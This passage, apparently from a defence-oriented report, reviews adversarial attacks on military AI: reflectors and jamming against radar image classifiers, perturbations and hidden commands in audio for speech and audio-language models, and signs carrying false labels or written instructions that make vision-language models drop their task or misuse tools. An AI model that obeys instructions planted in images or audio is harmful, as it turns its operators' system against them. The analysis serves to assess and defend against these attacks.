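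The attack was simulated without a reflector or radar, and the simulation favors the attacker. The software computed new points for each image, but an attacker could not rearrange the metal on a tank each time an aircraft passed. It also added the brightness of the points to the brightness of the vehicle. Peng and colleagues justify this by noting that the image processing is linear, but it is linear only until the software discards the phase. If the vehicle gives a pixel a brightness of 0.6 and the added point contributes 0.3, the real result can be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, with a typical value of about 0.67, whereas the simulation always gives 0.9.

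The third problem is that the method could put points in the radar shadow. The researchers chose this area because it reveals much of the vehicle's shape, but a reflector there would barely show because it receives hardly any signal. The shadow also moves when the radar images the vehicle from another side.

In response, *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) allowed points only on the vehicle itself, where they would also move with it. The team, which included researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, tested nine classifiers on 100 MSTAR images and reported much higher success rates than the earlier method achieved under the same rule. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier method, because the researchers computed its points without the rule and then deleted any that fell off the vehicle before scoring.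 They also simulated the points and assumed one known viewing direction for each image.

### Reflectors that have to work from every side

SAIPAS removes that last assumption. Lemeire and colleagues want one arrangement of corner reflectors that fools the classifier from any direction:

maximize (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*(*O*ₙ(vehicle) + *O*ₙ(reflectors)), *y*)

Here *O*ₙ is the radar image from viewing direction *n*, and the sum runs over *N* directions. This is expectation over transformations again, with the viewing angle as the distortion. The researchers replaced gradients with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the most successful arrangements. The search needs only the classifier's scores, although in their main test the researchers assumed that the attacker has full access to the model. They also assumed that the attacker knows the radar's specifications.

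A corner reflector gives a strong echo over only about 90 degrees, so covering every side takes at least four. Each is 0.3 meters across. The software traces 15 ways a pulse can bounce off a reflector's three plates, using a method that earlier work had found to agree closely with measured echoes. It then turns the result into an image with the same steps used for real echoes. The researchers computed a separate arrangement for each of the ten MSTAR vehicles. Their main target was AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images, which labels 99.6 percent of its test images correctly.

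| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing direction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact direction | Up to 99.2% |
| 1 | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 3 | Nothing | 40.7% |
| 4 | Nothing | 69.1% |
| 4, placed at random | Nothing | 7.4% |
| 8 | Nothing | 82.2% |

The first row shows how much earlier studies gained by assuming a known direction, although the researchers tested that reflector on the same image for which they had placed it. The random arrangement is the most informative control because its four reflectors also covered every side but fooled the classifier about a tenth as often. The effect depends almost entirely on the computed positions and angles, unlike with printed roof patches.

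That dependence also makes the attack fragile. It loses some of its effect if the vehicle moves or a soldier fixes a reflector in slightly the wrong place. Lemeire and colleagues note that the computed positions could block hatches or optical sights. Their simulation leaves out echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull. It also doesn't check whether the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector, so the search could place one where the hull would hide it from the direction it faces. The 69.1 percent is probably too high for a real vehicle, at least without a new search that accounts for the hull.

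An opponent without the target model's weights could still sometimes succeed. Arrangements computed on AConvNet fooled the AlexNet classifier in 76.9 percent of cases, but those computed on other models generally transferred less well.

A defender with several satellites can also image a vehicle from other angles. If errors in separate images were independent, AConvNet would mislabel a vehicle in all three images about 33 percent of the time. The three wrong labels would often disagree, which would itself be a warning sign.

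Other researchers have simulated reflective stickers and surfaces that change their reflection electronically. Lemeire and colleagues write that no one has physically demonstrated an attack on SAR recognition and that all evaluations rely on simulation. Corner reflectors are cheap, and radar satellite operators routinely use them for calibration, so a first field test wouldn't require unusual equipment.

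### Jamming signals

A transmitter gives the attacker more control than a piece of metal does. With digital radio frequency memory, a device records the radar's pulses and sends back altered copies, which the radar processes as real echoes. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to use jamming against a ship detector. Unlike an ordinary patch, the paper's patch subtracts a computed pattern from the ship's pixels, so the ship looks slightly dimmer but otherwise natural. A limit tied to the ship's brightness keeps the change small.

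The three researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the pattern on 100 images from a public collection of real radar images of ships. They had access to the weights of the detector, YOLOv5-M. The pattern lowered the detector's average precision, a combined score for finding objects and avoiding false alarms, from 97.9 to 37.2 percent. The best of three earlier patches, all designed for photographs, lowered it to 64.0 percent. This comparison favors the new method because the software used the correct labels to place the new patch on the ship but put the earlier ones at random positions.

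With the patch, the share of missed ships rose from 4 to 41 percent, but false alarms also rose, from about one per 23 images to one per image. The false alarms make the patch less useful to a captain who wants to avoid attention, because the software reports extra ships nearby.

The physical part of this attack is only a proposal. Zhang and colleagues at Fudan give an equation that adds a jamming signal to the radar's real echoes so that the processed image matches the dimmed one. They didn't compute such a signal or send one to a radar.

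Dimming pixels with a jammer would be hard, because the jammer must cancel part of each echo. Suppose it tries to halve a pixel's brightness at MSTAR's wavelength of 3.1 centimeters by sending an echo half as strong and exactly out of phase. If it misjudges the distance by 4 millimeters, the pixel becomes more than 10 percent brighter instead. The jammer would also have to track the radar this accurately along the radar's whole path. Flooding an area with noise is easier, but the noise is also easier to notice.

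### RAND's reflector test

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested corner reflectors on a detector instead of a classifier. They trained a RetinaNet detector to find vehicles and name their types, using a public dataset of MSTAR vehicles stitched into radar images of larger areas. They then computed the echo of a one-foot reflector and added it to the center of the vehicles.

The detector's mean average precision was 57 percent without reflectors, 32 percent with reflectors on the vehicles, and 57 percent with reflectors at random places in the scene. This score is averaged over the ten vehicle types, so it measures both finding a vehicle and identifying its type. After further training on vehicles with reflectors, the detector's score on them recovered to 56 percent.

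This experiment was also a simulation. The researchers wanted to generate complete radar images but lacked the computing power. They calculated the reflector's echo for the Ku band, which has shorter wavelengths than the X-band radar that recorded MSTAR, so the brightness of the added points is only approximate. To find the best places for three reflectors, they tried every position on a few images. The most effective arrangements placed all three close around one vehicle, which suggests that an opponent would need separate reflectors for each vehicle in a group.

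### Whether AI adds a weakness to SAR

RAND concludes that AI target recognition doesn't appear to add weaknesses to SAR that an opponent would exploit in practice, apart from attacks on the digital file. RAND gives three reasons. First, the defender can retrain its software to recognize vehicles under reflectors. Second, reflectors make a site more conspicuous, because simple software can find bright points without AI, and the defender could then send a camera or ask a person to look. Third, an opponent who can transmit convincing false echoes can exploit how SAR itself works to fool people as well as software, and so has no reason to use noise that fools only the AI.

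RAND's near-complete recovery applies to one fixed attack, because the retrained detector faced the same reflector in the same place. In SAIPAS, the position and angle of the reflectors made the difference between 7.4 and 69.1 percent, so training on reflectors at the center of a vehicle might not help much against reflectors elsewhere. An opponent who obtained the retrained model, or a similar one, could also compute a new arrangement. Retraining can evidently help, since Peng and colleagues report that training on their own scattering points improved a classifier's accuracy under attack by more than 40 percent on average, while training on ordinary pixel noise hardly helped.

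RAND's point about conspicuousness holds up better, although Lemeire and colleagues see it differently. They argue that an attacker has less need for subtlety because people find radar images so hard to interpret. They also set the reflectors' peak brightness at half that of the brightest points on the vehicles, so a filter for unusually bright points might not flag them. But a vehicle is itself a cluster of bright points, so a simple filter that ignores the classifier's label would find it with or without reflectors, and adding metal can't make it darker.

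An opponent with reflectors can therefore hope to disguise what a vehicle is, but has little hope of hiding that something is there. The disguise could still help if Blue's staff have time to review only the detections labeled as rocket launchers, because they may never see a launcher that the software labels a truck. The staff could check every detection in open desert, where a few vehicles stand out, but probably not on a busy road. RAND's conclusion fits open desert better than a busy road.

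The argument about transmitters is sound for an opponent who has one and can track the radar accurately. The Fudan study doesn't refute it, because a jammer precise enough to dim a ship in the computed pattern could probably also hide it from people. A small computed change might need less power than full concealment, or be harder for the radar's operators to notice, but neither has been measured. RAND left the effectiveness of transmitters to a specialized study. The argument also doesn't cover a poorly equipped force that has sheet metal and a public classifier but no jammer, and SAIPAS would matter most to that kind of attacker.

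### Foundation models and vision-language models

All of these experiments attacked classifiers or detectors trained for one narrow radar task. Developers also build SAR foundation models, which are trained on large collections of radar images and then adapted by others for particular tasks. If several military systems used the same published encoder, an opponent could use that encoder to compute reflector positions, as attackers of VLMs do with CLIP. The SAIPAS search would in principle need little change, because it would work on any model that returns a score. These simulations didn't test whether an arrangement would still work against the adapted models.

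A high attack success rate on a VLM that reads radar images could mean only that the model was unable to identify the vehicles even before the attack. An encoder trained mainly on photographs has been trained on few images that resemble a cluster of bright points next to a shadow. The VLMs that Su and colleagues tested on infrared scenes got most of the unaltered images wrong, and radar looks even less like a photograph. Researchers would first have to show that the model can identify the unaltered vehicles. MSTAR is a doubtful test for that, because its images are public and may have been in the model's training data.

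## Attacks on speech recognition, speaker identification and audio-language models

People who talk over a phone or radio can alter the sound before anyone intercepts it, whereas the crew of a vehicle can't change the pulses a radar sends. Zhang and colleagues at RAND built their signals intelligence scenario around this advantage. Red alters a voice message before sending it and Blue collects it, but a Red listener must still be able to understand the words.

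An attacker may want a wrong transcript, so that keyword searches find nothing. A speaker on a watch list may instead want to avoid being identified. An attacker can also try to make an audio-language model describe a recording incorrectly, for example by answering that the file is empty. An attack that achieves one of these goals may fail at another, because transcription depends on the words and speaker identification depends on the voice. The RAND team found no published attack that defeated both transcription and speaker identification at once.

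### How sound becomes model input

A four-second clip recorded at the usual 16,000 samples per second contains 64,000 samples. By the calculation in the linear example, changing every sample in the direction that helps the attack has about 253 times the effect of random noise of the same strength.

Some speech recognizers read audio samples directly. Others, including OpenAI's Whisper, first convert the samples into a spectrogram and take the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band. On this scale, raising a band from a millionth of the peak energy to a hundred-thousandth changes the input as much as raising it from a tenth of the peak to the full peak. Faint noise can therefore change the input a great deal in bands where the speech is weak.

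A loud sound makes quieter ones close to it in pitch and time harder to notice, an effect called masking. An attacker can exploit this by concentrating the perturbation where the speech is loud. But Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that simple filtering can remove such perturbations, so they chose a different way to hide theirs.

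Many studies describe the loudness of a perturbation with the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(*P*ₛ / *P*ₙ)

*P*ₛ is the power of the speech and *P*ₙ that of the perturbation. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the power of the perturbation, and at 30 decibels 1,000 times. Other studies only cap the perturbation's amplitude, on a scale where 1 is the largest value a file can hold. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hearing the Unspoken* that a cap is a poor guide to what people notice because the ear responds to energy. If speech has an average amplitude of 0.1, noise that stays at a cap of 0.02 is 14 decibels quieter than the speech, and noise that stays at 0.1 is just as loud.

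### Chosen transcripts and RAND's speaker test

In 2018, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that an attacker with a speech recognizer's weights could make it transcribe audio as almost any phrase. The recognizer estimated how likely each letter was for each short slice of sound. Their attack added noise to the audio and adjusted it until the letters of the chosen phrase became the most likely. They reported success in 100 percent of cases, and Zhang and colleagues found that the attack could be done in a reasonable computing time. The RAND team recorded the phrase "we plan on retreating" and altered the clip so that a recognizer transcribed it as "continue forward," with no perceptible difference in sound. The attack needed the weights and did not work reliably when the audio was played through the air.

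The team compared this sophisticated attack with three crude changes to the signal to find out whether the attack was worth the effort. They used clips of 100 Mandarin speakers and a program that picks the speaker from a list of known people.

| Change to the clip | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
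| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The 12-point drop from the gradient attack measures how well noise designed to fool a transcription model transfers to a speaker identifier. It is weak evidence of how well such an attack could hide a speaker, since an attack aimed at the identifier should do better. The report mentions one, FAKEBOB (2021), which needs only queries. It succeeded in 34 to 68 percent of transfer tests and 70 to 100 percent of over-the-air tests. Zhang and colleagues caution that experiments of this kind usually place the loudspeaker next to the microphone in a quiet room.

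According to the RAND report, reducing the sampling rate by just 10 percent significantly degraded identification, although people could not hear the change. If the clips started at 16,000 samples per second, they would still contain every frequency up to 7,200 hertz, so the lost information is unlikely to explain the errors. The software may instead have read the clips as if they still had the old rate. That would make a voice 11 percent faster and almost two semitones higher, and Blue could undo it by converting the clips correctly. RAND suggests training the identifier on many sampling rates or reducing every signal to the lowest common rate.

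Blue could also compare several calls. If the program names the right person in a third of clips and spreads its errors across everyone else, the right name will still come up most often across ten calls. Comparing calls won't help if the distortion always makes a voice resemble the same wrong person.

The crude changes are also easy to detect. When the team plotted the clips by their main statistical differences, the quiet, low-rate and static-filled clips formed separate groups, while those from the gradient attack were much harder to pick out. The gradient attack did less damage than the crude changes in this test, so Red has to choose between effectiveness and stealth.

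Finally, the researchers sent unaltered and attacked clips over a HackRF One, a small software-controlled radio. The received audio had so much static that the recognizer could not transcribe either set properly. Because it failed even on unaltered clips, the test gives no evidence that a perturbation can survive a radio link and only weak evidence that it can't. It does show that a person using a noisy radio may already have some of the protection an attack is meant to provide.

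### Interference with live transcription

Fitting a perturbation to one recording normally requires the whole recording, which doesn't exist yet while someone is talking. Xie and colleagues, from the University of Melbourne and the Australian defense research organization DST Group, tried to get around this by predicting the speech. Their system transcribes the first one to four seconds, and Llama 3, an open language model, predicts the next words. A small network then uses the sound and the text to produce a perturbation for a three-second stretch of the speech that follows.

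At 20 decibels, the perturbation raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, an open recognizer, from 2 percent to as much as 35.6 percent. White noise at the same level made almost no difference. The highest rate applies only if the perturbation is ready instantly, but the system takes about 0.6 seconds to produce it. With delays of half a second or a second, the error rate ranged from 11 to 21 percent and averaged 18 percent. A single fixed noise prepared in advance averaged 13 percent at the same delays. Predicting the words helps less under realistic conditions, and most of the transcript stays correct. The errors may be enough to spoil a search for a particular name, but they won't hide the subject of a long conversation.

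The perturbations also raised the error rate of HuBERT, a recognizer of similar design, to as much as 19 percent. They hardly affected Whisper, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4 percent. Xie and colleagues give several possible reasons, including that Whisper can use the surrounding words to correct a badly distorted sound. They added all the perturbations directly to audio files and left tests of playback through the air for future work.

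### Noise played at a phone

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio through the air. They used its weights to compute four seconds of noise, with an amplitude cap of 0.1, meant to make the model answer "Hey Qwen." They played the noise through the speaker of an HP Chromebook laptop, recorded it with an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model.

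Noise computed without allowing for distortion never worked when played through the air. The researchers then simulated the distortion during optimization, much as expectation over transformations does for images. They shifted the noise in time, added random noise and removed random frequency bands. Shifts and random noise alone left the success rate at zero. Shifts and missing bands raised it to 70 percent, and all three together raised it to 100 percent. These percentages come from ten answers generated with different random settings, so they are weak evidence of how the attack would perform in different rooms. The paper gives neither the distance between the laptop and the phone nor the loudness at the microphone.

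In a second attack, the noise only had to spoil the transcript of someone else's speech. The researchers used the encoder's weights to craft noise that pushed its vectors as far as possible from those of the clean speech. When they added the noise directly to audio files, under the same cap, the model's transcripts differed from those of the clean clips by 55 errors per 100 words, compared with 21 for random noise of similar strength. The team also played the noise alongside 25 recorded clips. The model transcribed one of them, "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing," as "Peter, look at the front of this dino." For these recordings, the paper reports how low a probability the model assigned to its own answers, not the number of wrong words.

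The researchers call the attack transferable, but they tested it only on Qwen2-Audio, using new operating instructions that included one to ignore background noise.

### One noise for any recording

Ziv and colleagues, whose reusable noise made Qwen2-Audio transcribe a planted command, also ran an attack using only the model's encoder. That encoder comes from Whisper, whose weights anyone can download. In their tests, the encoder attack used half the graphics memory of an attack through the whole model and ran 3.7 times as fast. At that speed, the full 30,000 optimization steps would take about an hour on one workstation graphics card.

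The success rate for "Hey Qwen" was 61 percent on one-second clips of single words and 79 percent on longer read speech. For "Unlock the door," the rates were 86 and 95 percent. The cap of 0.02 is a fifth of the one used in the laptop experiment, but the paper gives no signal-to-noise ratio. The reuse of Whisper's encoder is a good reason to expect the attack to transfer to related models, but the paper does not demonstrate this because it tests only one model.

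### Perturbations that resemble an echo

Chen and colleagues hid their perturbation as reverberation, the blend of echoes that a room adds to every sound. They cut a recording into pieces of about 0.2 seconds and gave each piece its own short pattern of echoes, starting from the echo of a real room. The optimizer then changed these patterns until the model gave the attacker's chosen answer, with a penalty for straying from natural reverberation. Since the attacker can't know what the user will ask, the researchers trained each recording on 100 requests and tested it on 100 others.

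The attacks targeted 13 open models, including Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and Voxtral-Mini. On average, the attacker's chosen words appeared in 89 to 95 percent of answers, depending on the attacker's goal. SpeechGPT was the exception, at 23 to 57 percent. It converts sound into a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens, which probably leaves the attacker fewer ways to steer it.

The signal-to-noise ratio was between 28.6 and 30 decibels, compared with 22 to 27 for the better of two conventional kinds of added noise. However, the researchers measured the ratio against a copy of the original that already had natural reverberation, so the difference from the untouched recording is larger. They call the attack imperceptible based on such scores and ran no listening tests. Still, an analyst who has never heard the original would have little reason to suspect a slight echo.

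One goal in the study was to make a model claim that the audio is empty or that it cannot process sound. This would help someone who wants an automated system to skip a recording. The attack also worked on longer recordings, where the researchers altered only 15 seconds. On the smallest model, the success rate fell from 97 percent for a one-minute recording to 58 percent for a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89 percent.

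They also sent altered files to three commercial voice services. The team had computed the perturbations on open versions of the models behind two of these services, so the attacker had something close to the target's weights. Attacks meant to make the model claim that the audio was empty or unreadable succeeded in 88 percent of cases on Microsoft's Phi-4 service and 97 percent on Mistral's Voxtral Mini. The same attacks succeeded in 57 percent of cases on Mistral's larger Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. The team sent only files that had already worked on its own copies, so an attacker who sent every file would succeed less often. The team writes that transfer between model families remains insufficient.

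| Study | Models | Strength of perturbation | Delivery | Closed services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | Amplitude up to 0.1 | Laptop to phone, distance not given | Not tested |
| Ziv and colleagues | Qwen2-Audio | Amplitude up to 0.02 | File | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | 13 open models | SNR of 28.6 to 30 dB, against an echoing copy | File | Three, with 14 to 98% success depending on the goal |

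Altered recordings can also carry commands. On the same three services, they made the model misuse its tools, for instance to search the web or download a file, in 41 to 65 percent of cases. This matters if a model that processes intercepted recordings can also send messages or run searches. A model that only writes transcripts has no tools to misuse, but a planted command could still end up in the transcript.

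### False cues without gradients

An attacker can sometimes make a model misdescribe a recording by adding speech to it. For *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026), Seth, Kumar and colleagues took recordings of everyday sounds and music and added a synthetic voice that claimed to have heard a sound that wasn't there. They then asked models either to describe everything in the recording or to answer a question that assumed the sound was there. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer accepted the sound as real. Its judgments matched people's on 92.4 percent of 200 examples.

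The table shows how often models accepted invented sounds that would have been plausible in the scene. The last column gives results for the leading question without the added voice.

| Model | Voice, neutral request | Voice, leading question | Leading question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.8% | 79.7% | 71.1% |
| Qwen 3-Omni | 47.9% | 95.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT 4 Audio | 96.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% |

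Most of the effect in the third column comes from the leading question, which an analyst can avoid asking. The second column is closer to what a speaker could achieve alone, but the study has no figure for the same neutral request without the added voice, so ordinary errors may account for part of it. In one example, a voice asked about a car horn before a piece of music played. Gemini described a wailing sound in the music as the horn and gave the times at which it could supposedly be heard.

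Someone who suspects that others are listening could mention an aircraft overhead or a train outside in the same way. This attack needs no access to model weights and no added noise, and it survives any codec that preserves the words. A person who listened to the call might also believe the remark, but would know that the speaker had only said it. A summary that lists a train among the background sounds omits that the speaker only mentioned it.

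### What phones and radios do to a perturbation

A traditional phone line carries frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 hertz, at 8,000 samples per second. A recording at 16,000 samples per second contains frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, so the line removes more than half of the range in which an attacker could place a perturbation. Newer mobile networks often carry up to about 7,000 hertz. A mobile phone then compresses the speech with a codec, which describes each slice of about 20 milliseconds as a filter that imitates the vocal tract and a signal that drives it. Some military digital radios use the same method at 2,400 bits per second, about a hundredth of the data rate of an uncompressed 16-bit recording at 16,000 samples per second. The receiver rebuilds speech that sounds like the speaker, but fine noise that doesn't resemble speech is mostly altered.

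None of the attacks on audio-language models described here went through a telephone codec. The nearest evidence comes from Sadasivan and colleagues, who processed their "Hey Qwen" noise before giving it to the model. The original file still worked when its sampling rate was raised or lowered by 20 percent, but not at 0.6 or 0.4 times the original rate. A phone line's rate falls between those two, at 0.5 times the original. The version recorded through the air failed at every changed rate. Noise removal stopped the recorded version only at the strongest setting.

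EnCodec, a neural network codec, was the most effective at blocking the attack. It cut the success rate to zero at every data rate from 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second, which overlaps the range of mobile phone codecs. At 24 kilobits per second, the attack succeeded half the time with the original file and never with the recorded version. EnCodec works differently from a phone codec, but both discard most of the original data.

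Ziv and colleagues' noise succeeded on 78 to 98 percent of the telephone-style recordings in one of their test sets. They added the noise after the phone had processed the audio, so the result shows that poor sound quality doesn't protect a recording from later alteration. It doesn't show that a perturbation survives a call.

Reverberation may survive better, because its energy follows that of the speech. Chen and colleagues tried to detect their altered files by distorting them and looking for changes in the model's output. One of the distortions was linear predictive coding, the method behind many phone codecs. Detection worked poorly, and they suggest that the distortions failed to remove the perturbation. They did not report whether the attack still succeeded on the distorted files, so this is only weak evidence that the perturbation survives.

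An attacker who knows the codec can include it in the optimization. Sadasivan and colleagues expect attackers to adapt this way, and their own noise became resistant to time shifts once they included those shifts in training. But the caller doesn't control which codec the network uses, how many times it converts the call, or what the interceptor does with the recording.

### Who could use such an attack

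The attack is easiest for someone who publishes a recording, as with images that arrive as files, because the perturbation doesn't have to pass through a phone or radio. A caller needs software on the phone or radio that alters the voice in real time, before transmission. Someone who can install such software can usually install an encrypted calling app instead. Zhang and colleagues left encryption out of their scenario because Blue's software could not usefully analyze encrypted signals.

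A perturbation therefore makes most sense when the speech has to stay unencrypted. A commander may need to reach many radios that can't decrypt, or a caller may fear that encrypted traffic will attract attention. Even then, the speaker rarely knows which recognizer the other side uses. This matters because, in the Whisper results, a perturbation that damaged two recognizers of one type hardly affected a third of another type.

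Even a poorly equipped group can make crude changes, because they require neither the model's weights nor knowledge of the model. In RAND's test, two of the three crude changes did more damage than the gradient attack. Such changes are less useful against an interceptor that has trained its software on noisy, badly sampled speech, which a signals agency has good reason to do even if nobody is attacking it.

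People who suspect a hidden microphone in a room control the sound there but not the microphone. They could play computed noise from a laptop, as in the Qwen2-Audio experiment, but a loud radio would probably work about as well and would also interfere with human listeners.

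## Written words, decoys and other deception that needs no gradients

An opponent can also mislead a model with things that any person can see and understand, such as words painted on a truck, an inflatable aircraft or tires laid on a wing. None of these requires access to the model's weights. Armies used decoys and camouflage long before image-recognition software existed, but written words became useful against software only once models could process text in images.

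### Why words in a scene sway a model

OpenAI trained its CLIP encoder on 400 million pictures and their captions from the web, so that the vector for each picture lies close to the vector for its caption. Captions often repeat the words visible in a photograph, so the encoder probably learned to read. To classify a picture, software compares its vector with those of the possible labels and picks the closest. Suppose a photograph of a truck scores 0.27 for "truck" and 0.22 for "school bus." If someone paints "school bus" on the truck and this raises the school bus score to 0.28, the software labels the truck a school bus.

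Researchers call this a typographic attack. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) summarizes a test in which handwritten labels lowered the accuracy of 99 models by an average of 26 percentage points. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) traces the effect to encoder components that carry an unusually large share of the information about words. Changing these components made several VLMs harder to fool without further training, which is good evidence that VLMs inherit much of the weakness from their encoders.

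A conventional detector treats letters as just another pattern, so painted words should have little effect on a system like Maven if only detectors process its images.

A false label, such as "school bus" on a truck, can mislead an image encoder on its own as well as a full VLM. A written instruction, such as "ignore this vehicle," works only if a language model treats words in the picture as a command. Researchers call this physical prompt injection. Developers can't make models ignore text, because analysts want them to read unit markings and license plates, so a good model would report a truck with "school bus" painted on it.

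### False labels and signs in front of drones and robots

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to surveillance work, an attack on CloudTrack, a program that lets a drone search for a vehicle from a description in words. A detector finds the cars in view, and a VLM checks each one against the description. In one simulated scene, the VLM was looking for a Santa Cruz police car. It rejected an unmarked police cruiser but accepted a civilian car on which the researchers had put the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ".

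They also tested a driving program, a drone that had to choose between an empty and a crowded rooftop for an emergency landing, and a small robot car with a second vehicle in its way. The table shows how often the VLM gave the attacker's answer on pictures the researchers had not used to design the sign. They printed the signs only for the robot car and added the others to the pictures digitally.

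| Task | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle search by drone | GPT-4o | 0% | 91.0% |
| Vehicle search by drone | InternVL2.5 | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 71.4% |
| Drone landing | InternVL2.5 | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
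| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |

In the driving test, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's answer a third of the time even with no sign in view, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading ability, which suggests that a more capable successor could be easier to fool this way.

The choice of words mattered more than their appearance. In the vehicle search, the right words in plain colors fooled GPT-4o in 87 percent of cases, and optimizing the colors raised that to 92 percent. Optimizing the colors helped much more in the landing test, raising the rate from 26 to 73 percent. Badly chosen words worked in 0 and 6 percent of cases. To find good words, the researchers assumed that the attacker could query the model and knew its operating instructions. Few opponents know a classified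 system's instructions, but they could easily guess that a military is looking for missile launchers.

In the vehicle search, the label led the software to the wrong car. Hiding a launcher is harder, because the label has to override the launcher's visible features. The test of 99 models is better evidence for this use, and the average effect there was much smaller.

Iranmanesh and Liu had a simulated household robot search for an object after putting stickers with that object's name on other objects. In 67.8 percent of 59 trials, the robot mistook one of the stickered objects for its target. The researchers had changed the robot's software to let CLIP overrule its standard detector, which they say is not affected by text, so the rate applies to a robot they had deliberately made vulnerable. A more general finding is that the robot stored the wrong label in its map and kept acting on it after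 the sticker had left its view. Surveillance software that labels a vehicle and then tracks it could keep a wrong label in the same way.

Words seem to lose most of their effect when they are made faint enough to escape notice. *Nearly Solved?* (2024), a study of fake-video detection, added white text that looked like a file path to the corner of each picture, at 7 percent opacity. The text changed GPT-4o's verdict in only 6.64 percent of cases, and in some of those the model's explanation didn't mention it.

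An opponent who publishes many altered pictures also has to avoid repeating the same words, because a moderator could spot the repetition. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, used CLIP to match a different text to each picture. This improved the success rate by 21 percent over random matching. Texts chosen this way also worked on the vision-language model InstructBLIP.

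### Written instructions

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, tested written instructions on ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all now about two years old. In two simulators, one of city streets and one of indoor rooms, they put a message on an ordinary object such as a paper bag. The models had to answer questions about the scene, such as the number of traffic lights, plan a task such as inspecting a building's windows, or choose a direction toward a destination. The message told the model to drop its task and output a particular word, and the attack counted as a success if that word appeared in the answer.

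The attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in 47 of the 60 combinations of model, task and simulator, with a maximum of 98 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most resistant, at 16 to 35 percent, perhaps because it read text in images less well. The researchers then ran six of the models on a real ground vehicle with a camera that had to navigate indoors and outdoors. The attack succeeded 80 to 98 percent of the time overall, but the rate depended heavily on the distance to the message and the viewing angle.

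| Model | 1 m | 3 m | 5 m | 60 degrees to one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 82% | 36% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 77% | 21% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 89% | 28% | 31% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 85% | 31% | 9% |
| Gemini Flash | 92% | 76% | 17% | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 50% | 5% | 3% |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint, but these figures contradict that. A larger sign would work from farther away, because the attack loses effectiveness mainly when the camera can no longer resolve the letters.

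They also give no measured success rate without the message, and state only in a figure caption that the systems answered correctly in the benign examples. The missing rate matters because "stop" was one of the six actions the vehicle could choose, so a target word like that could appear without any attack. The robot car tests by Burbano and colleagues suggest that the correction for this might be small for GPT-4o and larger for weaker models.

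The messages also addressed the model as Nova, the name in its operating instructions. In a small preliminary test, all four chatbots obeyed a message with the right name, two obeyed one with no name, and none obeyed one with a wrong name. Opponents may know that a military system is called Maven, but they probably don't know the model's name in its instructions, so the attack would likely succeed less often against such a system than in these tests.

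Language is another limit. English messages succeeded in 85 to 98 percent of cases, while Chinese messages succeeded in 88 percent on GPT-4o but only 12 to 58 percent on the other five models. An opponent might therefore need an English sign in a place where people don't normally write in English.

### Letters seen from above

None of these experiments used satellite images, and the drone views were simulated. Capital letters need roughly 5 by 7 pixels each to be clear, plus a one-pixel gap between letters, so "SCHOOL BUS" would be about 59 pixels wide. In a satellite image with 0.3 meters per pixel, the words would have to be about 18 meters long and 2.1 meters high, which is too long for a truck but fits a warehouse roof or a field. In a drone image with 0.056 meters per pixel, they would have to be about 3.3 meters long and 0.4 meters high, which fits on the roof of a truck.

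These are minimum sizes. Blur makes small letters harder to read, and if the model's software shrinks the image to a third of its width, the words have to be three times as long. In Ling and colleagues' simulated streets, the attack almost stopped working when the object with the message filled 3 percent of the image, and often failed at 5 percent. In a satellite tile 300 meters wide, 5 percent is a square 67 meters across. The number of pixels per letter probably matters more than the share of the image, so a smaller share may be enough in a sharp picture. Either way, words seem practical against low-flying drones and ground cameras, but against satellites only on large, fixed surfaces.

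### Tires, painted outlines and inflatable aircraft

In the autumn of 2023, satellite images showed tires on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base. Business Insider's *Russia is piling tires on top of its prized bombers, images show* (2023) described this as a possible attempt to confuse Ukraine's missiles. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* suggested that the tires could break up an aircraft's infrared signature and confuse missiles that compare the scene with a stored picture, but called the tactic's effectiveness unknown.

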